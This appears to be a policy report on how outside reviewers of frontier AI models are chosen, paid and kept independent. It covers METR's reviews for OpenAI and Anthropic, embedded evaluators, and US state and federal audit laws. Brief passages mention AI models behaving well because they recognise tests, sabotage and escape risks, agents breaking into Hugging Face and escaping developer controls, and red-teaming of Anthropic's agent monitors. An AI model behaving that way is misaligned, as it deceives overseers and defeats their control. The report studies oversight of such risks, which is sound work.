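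OpenAI also set the scope of the review. METR (2025) reports that a recommendation was in scope only if it concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or add new ones, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. The review would therefore have excluded, for example, harm from a version that a biology start-up had extensively retrained and published. This is a significant omission for an open-weight model, because the developer can't stop later users from retraining the model and publishing their own versions.

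The reviewers saw an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from trial runs on a different model, o4-mini. METR then made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented eight. It followed five of the seven about drawing out the model's full abilities but only two of the six that asked for additional tests. It also supplied one of three requested pieces of information and did not adopt the one suggested safeguard. OpenAI counted nine, and may have included an urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed.

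One urgent request from outsiders concerned ProtocolQA, a test that covers laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so ProtocolQA could have been what kept a model out of the High category. In response, OpenAI improved the evaluation by correcting errors in the test, rerunning all the models and adding training material made up of procedures with deliberate mistakes.

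OpenAI only partly met METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model High. It said it judged the evidence as a whole. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR could check how OpenAI measured the model's abilities, but not how dangerous the model would have had to be to change OpenAI's verdict.

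METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, which came out in October 2025, after the weights were public. OpenAI requested one material change. METR had described how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria by comparing the published paper with an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. METR removed the comparison and said its conclusions had not changed. Readers know that the deleted passage concerned the most important recommendation OpenAI hadn't fully adopted, but they can't judge how much it would have told them.

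### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had more information and was more openly critical when it reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. These reviews also examined Anthropic's own case for safety. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* distinguishes reviewing a developer's case from producing new evidence and suggests that the two jobs need quite different skills.

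The first report covered the risk that the model might sabotage the work people gave it, for instance by hiding flaws in safety research or escaping human control. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But METR thought the model might have behaved well in some tests because it recognized them as tests, and that Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of what the model could do on its own.

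Anthropic gave METR the full text of the report, including five passages removed from the public version. METR judged that publishing these passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and little benefit for the public, although it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them. This gave readers an independent opinion on the redactions, which bond investors and drug trial subjects don't usually get.

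METR also dropped or softened some criticisms after Anthropic answered its questions privately. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, and METR at first had significant doubts about how the company described the scan. METR reduced its objection to a minor one after Anthropic shared more results, including that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks and that staff had checked those tasks by hand.

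As with the credit ratings in Bonsall's study, outsiders can't easily tell whether the reviewer became more favorable because it learned something or because it wanted to please its client. METR reduced this problem by marking which objections had changed after private correspondence and often describing what it had learned. In one case, though, it said only that Anthropic had shared "some information", so readers have to trust METR's judgment.

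In the second report, Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50% chance". METR pointed out that even if all 16 had chosen it, the answers would have been consistent with a risk of anything from 0 to 50 percent.

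Five employees initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review. It also objected that the survey's title and wording might have nudged employees toward reassuring answers, and that Anthropic had followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk.

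METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

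A reviewer working before release wouldn't have that record of public use. For an open-weight model, the record would also come too late, because the weights would already be public. METR's agreement with Anthropic's conclusion therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's evidence would have been good enough to support a decision to release.

METR began the formal review on March 6, 2026, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and published in May. The updated version left out one significant and one minor criticism because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report, including the claim about the survey. METR also published the original and recommended that people read it. The public could therefore see both versions, whereas an issuer that restructured a bond after a disappointing preview could hide the rating agency's first opinion.

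Anthropic's agreement with METR let it remove sensitive information and gave it a general power to veto publication, though METR could say publicly that a review was under way. Anthropic made no redactions and did not use the veto. But a reviewer who knows that a client can suppress a report may soften it to get it published, and outsiders could not tell if that had happened. METR said it wanted future agreements to drop the veto.

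### The pledges to embed evaluators

In most outside evaluations, the evaluator sends requests to a model over the internet. An *embedded* evaluator instead works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first trials. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluators could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

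In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give embedded evaluators a permanent place, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that within weeks both companies were seeking significant control over publication. The companies worried about losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

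The companies' concern about secrets is legitimate, but some of the proposed protections would make evaluators more dependent on the developers they review. One would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the ban covered the whole organization, not just individual staff, a paid evaluator could end up with a single client. In the earlier example, an evaluator in that position would gain by being lenient unless it was certain to be exposed and completely ruined as a result.

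Developers choose their own evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic has named four conditions for evaluators: expertise, economic and operational independence from the developer, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture could therefore lose much more than an evaluation fee by offending Anthropic, just as a garage in New York could lose years of repair work by failing a customer's car. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators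 should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that more than 200 researchers had signed a letter calling for independent reviews by October.

Anthropic planned for nonprofit evaluators to use their own money. In October it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and nearly the same access as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, examine a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR has reached the top level so far.

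In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the projects are worthwhile but fall well short of what Altman promised. The projects are short pilots, and the evaluators can't use the company's internal messaging or speak freely with whomever they like. METR will study one large training run, a narrower task than the survey of misbehavior it had proposed.

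The current terms for three of the evaluators differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Faculty at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose it | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Payment | Own funds, under Anthropic's plan for nonprofits | Anthropic pays | OpenAI offers payment to all its assessors, and some decline |
| Access | Six people with nearly the access of Anthropic's risk assessors, but no customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Anthropic was still settling the details in October | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff |
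| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute | Anthropic was still settling the details in October | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |

Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumors, but it weakens one of the main advantages of being in the building, which is hearing things the company hasn't written down.

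Employees may also have become more cautious. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk.

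Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence. But a company that might later want to sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and a list of fees wouldn't show that.

### Leniency, or only the conditions for it

In these cases developers usually hold most of the four powers, the conditions under which reviewers elsewhere became lenient, but the cases do not show that any AI evaluator was lenient. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in both 2026 reviews, as a lenient reviewer would have, but it also called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which a reviewer mainly trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do. In October METR also published an account of new weaknesses that a METR employee and a Redwood employee had found in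 OpenAI's monitoring.

However, METR is an atypical evaluator. It has its own money and a strong reputation, and it explains its terms in unusual detail. If leniency is a problem, it is more likely among evaluators that depend on fees and publish little.

The AI failures of 2026 don't settle the question either. Charnock and colleagues note that agents escaped their developers' controls before those controls had received any meaningful independent scrutiny. That lack of review is a serious problem, but it isn't evidence that reviewers were lenient. When an AAA bond defaulted, by contrast, investors could identify the agency that had rated it.

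Even when a reviewed model causes harm, it may be hard to tell whether the evaluator was lenient or made an honest mistake. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that test results are often a poor guide to how a model will behave elsewhere (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An evaluator can therefore reasonably blame the state of the science for almost any error, so its concern for its reputation protects less against leniency than it would in a field with better tests.

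The best available test would be to compare reports on the same model from an evaluator paid by the developer and a publicly funded one. Developers can prevent this comparison by declining to submit a model to one of the evaluators.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

A larger sample of AI audits comes from New York City, though these audits cover a different risk, bias in hiring. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers that screen job applicants with certain software must get a bias audit every year and publish a summary. The employer can choose the auditor, as long as the auditor is independent.

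The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. In US employment cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The law doesn't require any particular ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the software.

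In the law's first year, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues. They found only 18 audit reports, nearly all with impact ratios above 0.8. Lenient auditors could produce that pattern, but so could fair software or employers who withheld bad results. The law made withholding them easy because it covers software only if it substantially helps to make the decision, and employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs does. For the same reason, a missing report didn't prove that an employer had broken the law.

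Those figures are now dated. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. They did not recalculate the impact ratios, so the gap shows weak enforcement rather than bias among the companies' auditors. The department relied on complaints to find violations and had received two in two years. The city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made about hiring software.

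## What AI audit laws and bills say about choosing and paying the auditor

New York City's hiring law lets employers choose their own auditors. The American laws and bills of 2026 on auditing the most advanced AI also let developers choose theirs. They differ on whether a developer must have an audit, what the auditor must judge, and who receives the report.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest AI developers to undergo an outside audit every year. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, and the audits begin on January 1, 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. Those states only make developers describe how they use outside assessors.

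The law covers developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which analyzes a California bill and also reviews other states' laws.

Under the rules described in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the developer hires the auditor, but neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's results. The auditor must also have shown competence, for instance by having employed experts in the safety of advanced models.

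The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include following its own *frontier AI framework*, a published plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. A developer with a vague framework could easily comply, and an honest auditor would have to report that it had. But checking whether a company kept its promises leaves an auditor less discretion than judging whether it promised enough. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, auditors tended to favor their clients when the rules gave no clear answer.

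The developer receives the report and must publish a high-level summary within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. It must also publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. A developer therefore can't keep a bad audit secret, although redactions may hide some details from the public.

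### Voluntary verification in California

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing on September 9, 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a category of state-designated auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. The bill stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025, so some older commentary describes it as dead. The Senate revived it in January 2026, and the final votes were 67–6 in the Assembly and 39–0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

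The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for designating IVOs. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but it can't accept terms that tie the payment or its size to the result. It must also have no "operational or management dependence" on the company. The law is less strict about financial dependence, requiring only that an IVO ensure its financial relationships don't affect its judgment. An IVO that earned most of its income from one developer could claim to meet that standard, unless the agency set a stricter one.

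Each applicant proposes the tests and methods it would use. This lets IVOs adapt as the science changes, but even if every IVO applies its methods honestly, it also gives developers more to gain from looking for the one whose methods are most likely to favor their models. An earlier version of the bill would have had a seven-member state commission set common standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the necessary expertise. The enacted law has no commission.

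A developer might hire an IVO voluntarily to reassure customers or to prepare for lawsuits. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, under SB 813 an audit that followed a recognized standard is relevant to the case but not conclusive. A developer could therefore want an audit mainly for its value in court, which resembles the regulatory reliance on credit ratings that White criticizes. The parallel is weaker because a court can ask how thorough the audit was, while a bank regulator before the crisis simply accepted the rating.

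Every year, an IVO must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The law doesn't specify who must receive the IVO's assessments of AI models.

The other California law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This is an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen probably wouldn't count unless state law required such a test.

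AB 1405 has the more detailed rules on conflicts of interest. An auditor can't take on an audit if it has a financial, business or employment relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence, and it can't audit its own work. It also can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the matter under audit. An individual auditor can't seek or accept employment with the client during the audit. An earlier version would also have banned accepting a job with the client for 12 months afterward, but under the final text an auditor could start negotiating for one the day after the audit ends.

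The law allows auditors to accept reasonable pay from the client. It doesn't expressly ban results-based fees, although a bonus for a clean report would be hard to reconcile with the general rule on independence. The auditor gives its report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. After an unfavorable voluntary audit, a company could keep the report private and hire another auditor.

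Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the California laws were a first step toward a system with more required audits. If she is right, the rules on auditors' conflicts of interest will matter more as laws require more audits.

### Two kinds of review in the FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would go further than any of the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed that the bill had not moved past referral to two House committees.

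The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, provides for both compliance audits and assessments by federally licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). A developer would need a yearly compliance audit if it had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the previous three years. As in Illinois, the developer would choose the auditor, neither could have a financial interest in the other, and no payment could depend on the result.

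A developer that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period would also have to retain an IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, meaning that the expected benefits of its models outweighed their catastrophic risks. This question is much more useful than whether the company followed its own plan, but answering it requires far more judgment, so a lenient IVO could more easily defend a favorable answer.

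The bill explicitly bans results-based fees only in its rules for compliance audits. The section on IVOs doesn't mention fees. Section 3 instead directs a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules on conflicts of interest within 180 days of enactment. IVOs would have to report their funding sources and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts. The Under Secretary could license only an applicant that had "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". The bill leaves the regulations to define how an organization hired by AI developers would do this. They could ban results-based fees or limit how much income an IVO received from one client.

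### What the government would see

At least once every six months, an IVO would have to send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. The report would have to describe any limits the developer had placed on the IVO's access. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and the Under Secretary could review redactions that officials considered too broad. By contrast, when METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, it had agreed to let the company veto publication.

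Simultaneous delivery would stop a developer from suppressing a finished report. It might not stop the developer from influencing a draft, because the bill doesn't forbid an IVO from sharing one. Sharing drafts can be useful, as METR's exchanges with Anthropic showed, but the government wouldn't necessarily learn which criticisms an IVO had dropped from the draft.

The Under Secretary could also require the developer to obtain an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This could work like the back-checks in Gujarat, which a separate team carried out, but the bill doesn't say that another IVO must do the extra assessment. Unless the regulations ruled this out, an IVO could check its own work.

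The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. An IVO could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer had failed to make them. This would give an IVO a strong reason to put its criticisms in writing.

The earlier example described a reviewer with four equal clients. If exposure cost that reviewer half its income, it would stay strict only if the risk of exposure were above 50 percent. If exposure led to revocation and cost it all its income, a risk above 25 percent would be enough. That is still a high probability for errors this hard to establish, so the strength of the threat would depend heavily on how often the government ordered second assessments.

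Lawsuits would add little to the threat, because the bill would make IVOs immune from claims over catastrophic harm by models they had assessed, unless someone could prove that an IVO's willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Dimitrov and colleagues' finding that rating agencies facing more liability gave lower but not more accurate ratings supports this immunity. But immunity would also remove a penalty that might deter carelessness, leaving the license as the main protection against it.

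Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, welcomed the bill for creating a "competitive market of independent verifiers". Competition could improve the verifiers' methods, but developers would choose their own verifiers, and in most economic models of credit ratings, competition for clients encourages leniency. Fathom responds that the government could revoke the license of a verifier whose work failed in practice.

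Competition among IVOs might be weak at first. Several business groups called the supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If the government had licensed only one or two IVOs, a developer would have trouble replacing a strict one. As more IVOs entered the market, developers could more credibly threaten to switch. The bill would require GAO, Congress's auditor, to report every year on the size of this market and on any threats to the IVOs' independence.

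If Congress passed the bill, it could also displace the Illinois audits. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the bill would stop states from imposing new catastrophic-risk audit obligations on developers, and lists SB 315 among the laws this provision targets. Developers would still choose and pay their compliance auditors under nearly the same limits.

### The laws and the bill compared

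| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audits | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 9, 2026 | Signed September 9, 2026 | Signed July 6, 2026 | Bill in House committees as of early September | Bill in House committees as of early September |
| Is review required? | No | No | Yes, every year | Yes, every year | Yes, with a report at least every six months |
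| Who chooses the reviewer? | The company | The company | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who pays? | The company may pay market rates | The company may pay reasonable rates | The developer may pay | The developer may pay | Not specified |
| What does it bar? | Results-based pay; operational or management dependence | Relationships likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work | Results-based pay; a financial interest in either direction | Results-based pay; a financial interest in either direction | Left mostly to regulations |
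| Who gets the report first? | Not specified | The company | The developer | The developer | The government and the developer together |
| Who can remove the reviewer's license or registration? | State agency | State agency | Published summaries mention no license | No license | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| When does it start? | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 | January 1, 2028 | One year after enactment | One year after the government licenses an IVO able to take clients |

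Under the Illinois and FRONTIER Act audit requirements, a company that grows large enough to be covered only after the general start date would have 90 days to comply.

### What a ban on results-based fees leaves in place

A ban on results-based fees prevents a developer from promising an auditor $1 million for its work and another $500,000 for a clean report. It also prevents the practice, common in credit ratings before 2008, of paying only the agency whose rating the bank used. The ban therefore removes the reason to lie in Bolton and colleagues' model, in which an agency earns nothing for honestly giving a bad rating.

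The auditor can still lose the next contract. Suppose a developer pays $1 million for each annual audit, and an auditor that pleases it can expect nine more years of work. At a discount rate of 8 percent, those later audits are worth about $6.2 million today. The ban protects this year's $1 million, but the developer can still withhold the rest by hiring someone else. A legal requirement for annual audits makes this problem worse in one respect, because it guarantees there will be a next contract to win.

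Fixed fees did not prevent leniency at the New York garages, which passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment also favored their clients despite fixed fees.

Neither the enacted laws nor the bill guarantees an auditor a fixed term or limits a developer's power to replace it, as far as their published texts and summaries show. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding to make evaluators financially independent of any single developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but none of these measures would create such a fund.

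An auditor's other business with a developer can also matter more than the audit fee. The FRONTIER Act bars a compliance auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other but doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a consulting contract or a joint business would. Anthropic, for example, has a joint business with Accenture and chose Accenture's AI unit to lead its evaluations. AB 1405 would probably handle such a case better because it explicitly covers business relationships, but it applies only to covered AI audits.

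### Reviewers approached and dropped

Neither the California laws nor the FRONTIER Act's provisions on audits and IVOs require a company to disclose which auditors it approached and rejected. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of what an Illinois audit report must contain doesn't include earlier or rejected auditors either. A developer could therefore ask several candidates how they would judge its safeguards and hire the most lenient one. The 2008 agreements between New York's attorney general and rating agencies at least required the agencies to disclose the deals that banks had shown them.

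The federal bill would make shopping harder in another way. The government would also receive the IVO's finished report, so the developer couldn't discard it as a bank could discard a rating preview. The developer would have to shop earlier, when candidates knew less about its models and could give only a rough idea of their conclusions. The government would also learn the IVO's name after each assessment, so it would notice if the developer switched, though it wouldn't necessarily learn why.

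### Audits that come after release

These audits wouldn't necessarily come before a model's release. An Illinois auditor visits once a year, so a developer could publish a model's weights months before the next audit. That audit could still show that the developer had broken its own rules, but nobody could recall the weights.

Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing an existing model's weights would count as a substantial change in deployment if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would have to publish a report on the model's risks by the time of release, including how far it had used outside assessors. But the bill wouldn't require the developer's IVO to approve the release. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after the change, and the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but by then people might already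 have downloaded the weights.

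## Arrangements that could keep AI release review independent

Under the laws and the federal bill of 2026, AI developers would still hire their own auditors, and a developer could publish a model's weights before an auditor examined them. Researchers, policy groups and some developers have suggested other ways to choose, pay and check reviewers. Few of these ideas have been tried in AI, so most of the evidence for them comes from the older fields.

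### The case for letting developers choose

Supporters of independent verification organizations (IVOs) see competition among them as a strength. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, traces the FRONTIER Act's approach to the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023. The government would set the outcomes, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way to achieve them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version that would reward participating developers with protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which turned the idea into model legislation.

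Technical rules in a statute can go out of date within months, while a private verifier can change its tests at once and recruit engineers from AI companies. If several verifiers try different methods, others can copy the ones that work. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* points out that under this arrangement developers would no longer set the standards and test their own models.

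King expects competition to reward good verifiers, because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer could avoid all three and still prefer a lenient verifier. In King's account, the pressure to be strict comes mainly from the Department of Commerce, which could revoke a verifier's license.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and a fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks this pressure would be too weak. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that IVOs would depend on repeat business from the developers they cleared, as rating agencies did, so competition would push them toward leniency. Weil adds that the government would need enough expertise to second-guess IVOs in order to catch lenient ones, and that with this expertise it would need IVOs much less.

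The dilemma is less severe than Weil suggests. In Gujarat, engineers rechecked only a fifth of the sampling points, and false reports still fell sharply under the new system. A government institute could have the skill to repeat some reviews even if it lacked the staff to do them all.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank report that Fathom funded, replies to Weil that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas IVOs would need a public license. It adds that Connecticut's law and an Ohio bill bar an IVO's staff from working for the companies they verify or owning shares in them. But the Dodd-Frank Act created an SEC office to oversee the rating agencies, and Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the agencies became more willing to issue downgrades that would cost their clients money. The limits on staff also don't stop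 the IVO itself from depending on fees.

A voluntary pilot in Connecticut may provide some direct evidence. From July 2027 the state can license up to five IVOs, and the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot.

### How AI differs from bonds and drug trials

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that other professions often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once one client supplies 10 or 15 percent of its fees. If all its clients paid the same, an AI evaluator would need at least ten of them to stay within the 10 percent limit, or seven for the 15 percent limit. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an evaluator that specialized in them could hardly meet either limit.

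Developers also control access to their models. A rating agency can form at least a rough opinion of a company from its public accounts, but nobody outside the developer can test an unreleased model without permission. Brundage and colleagues say that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks of access and often get only days, and that they may soften their criticism to avoid losing access to later models. Changing who pays the evaluators would not remove that pressure.

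Clients often help to write the tests used to evaluate their AI systems. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that "a hundred percent of the time" she works with clients to define what "good" means. This can make a test more relevant, but it also gives the reviewed party influence over the standard it has to meet. AI tests also change quickly, which makes an evaluator's record less informative, because accuracy on last year's tests may be a poor guide to accuracy on this year's.

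Harm may be harder to trace to a model's release than a default is to trace to a credit rating. Someone who misuses a downloaded model leaves no record with the developer and may have retrained the model or combined it with others. Investigators might never learn which model helped, let alone who reviewed it. Safeguards that rely on reputation or lawsuits are therefore likely to work less well for open-weight models than safeguards that check the reviews directly.

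### Assignment by lot or by a public body

If someone other than the developer assigned the evaluator, leniency would no longer help an evaluator win the work. The experiment in Gujarat worked this way, as would Senator Franken's proposed rating board have done. For AI, a public body could keep a list of qualified evaluators, remove any with a conflict of interest, and choose one at random when a developer announced a release. The body could instead pick the evaluator it considered best, which would make better use of expertise but give developers a reason to lobby it.

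Assigning evaluators to developers would stop developers from shopping around for the official review, as long as they couldn't get a different evaluator by changing the model slightly. It would also remove evaluators' main commercial reason to cater to developers. But a developer could still give an evaluator it disliked too little time or a poorly configured model, so evaluators would also need a legal right to adequate access.

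The evidence for assignment is stronger than for most of the other proposals, but in Gujarat it was only one of several changes. Specialization also makes assignment harder in AI. Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so a draw that ignored expertise could send a question about pathogens to the wrong group. If only one group could answer the question well, there would be no other suitable group to include in the draw.

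The pool of staff is also small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that nonprofits and government institutes together had perhaps a few hundred full-time employees working on safety evaluations of the most advanced AI. Until that number grows, requiring an assigned review of every release could cause long delays or hurried reviews.

### A central pool funded by developers

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate after a set period. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. By the paper's figures, this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, close to what large American companies pay for a financial audit.

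This plan addresses both shopping and catering because the fund would choose the assessors as well as pay them. A fund that only paid them would do much less, as Duflo and colleagues warned about pollution auditors.

Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to recruit the founding members of a voluntary fund and provide the first money. An assessor could then safely offend one company but might hesitate to publish something that embarrassed all of them, since together they could stop contributing. A compulsory levy would prevent companies from withholding money, although legislators could still cut the levy.

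Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and businesses that use AI in risky settings. They don't recommend any of these yet because the evidence is so limited, but they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

### Back-checks by a government institute

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron scandal to oversee companies' financial auditors. The new body would set standards, inspect audits and revoke the credentials of bad auditors. An institute with its own technical staff could also repeat a random sample of tests on the same model.

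Back-checks make evaluators less likely to favor whoever pays them, because they raise the risk of being caught. The evidence from Gujarat supports back-checks, and tentatively supports them even where plants still hired their own auditors. Back-checks don't stop a developer from shopping for an evaluator whose honest mistakes favor the developer, although they could catch some of those mistakes.

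Two teams can get different results from an AI model without either being lenient. One may be better at drawing out the model's abilities, or the developer may have updated the model between the tests. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes switch to a weaker version during busy periods without telling evaluators. The developer would therefore have to preserve the exact version the evaluator tested, and the evaluator would have to record its methods in enough detail for the institute to repeat the tests.

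There are also few AI release reviews to sample. Suppose each of five evaluators completes four a year, and the institute repeats a random fifth of them. An evaluator would have a 59 percent chance of facing at least one back-check in a year (1 − 0.8⁴). That might deter deliberate leniency, but the institute would need years of back-checks to show that an evaluator was slightly too generous. For open-weight releases, the institute would do better to check every clearance before the developer publishes the weights.

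### A register of every reviewer approached

A register would show how many evaluators an AI developer had consulted and what happened to each review. The HHS inspector general recommended this kind of disclosure for ethics boards in 1998, but the FDA later rejected it. Brundage and colleagues suggest a related public tracker listing each company's lead auditor and recent conclusions.

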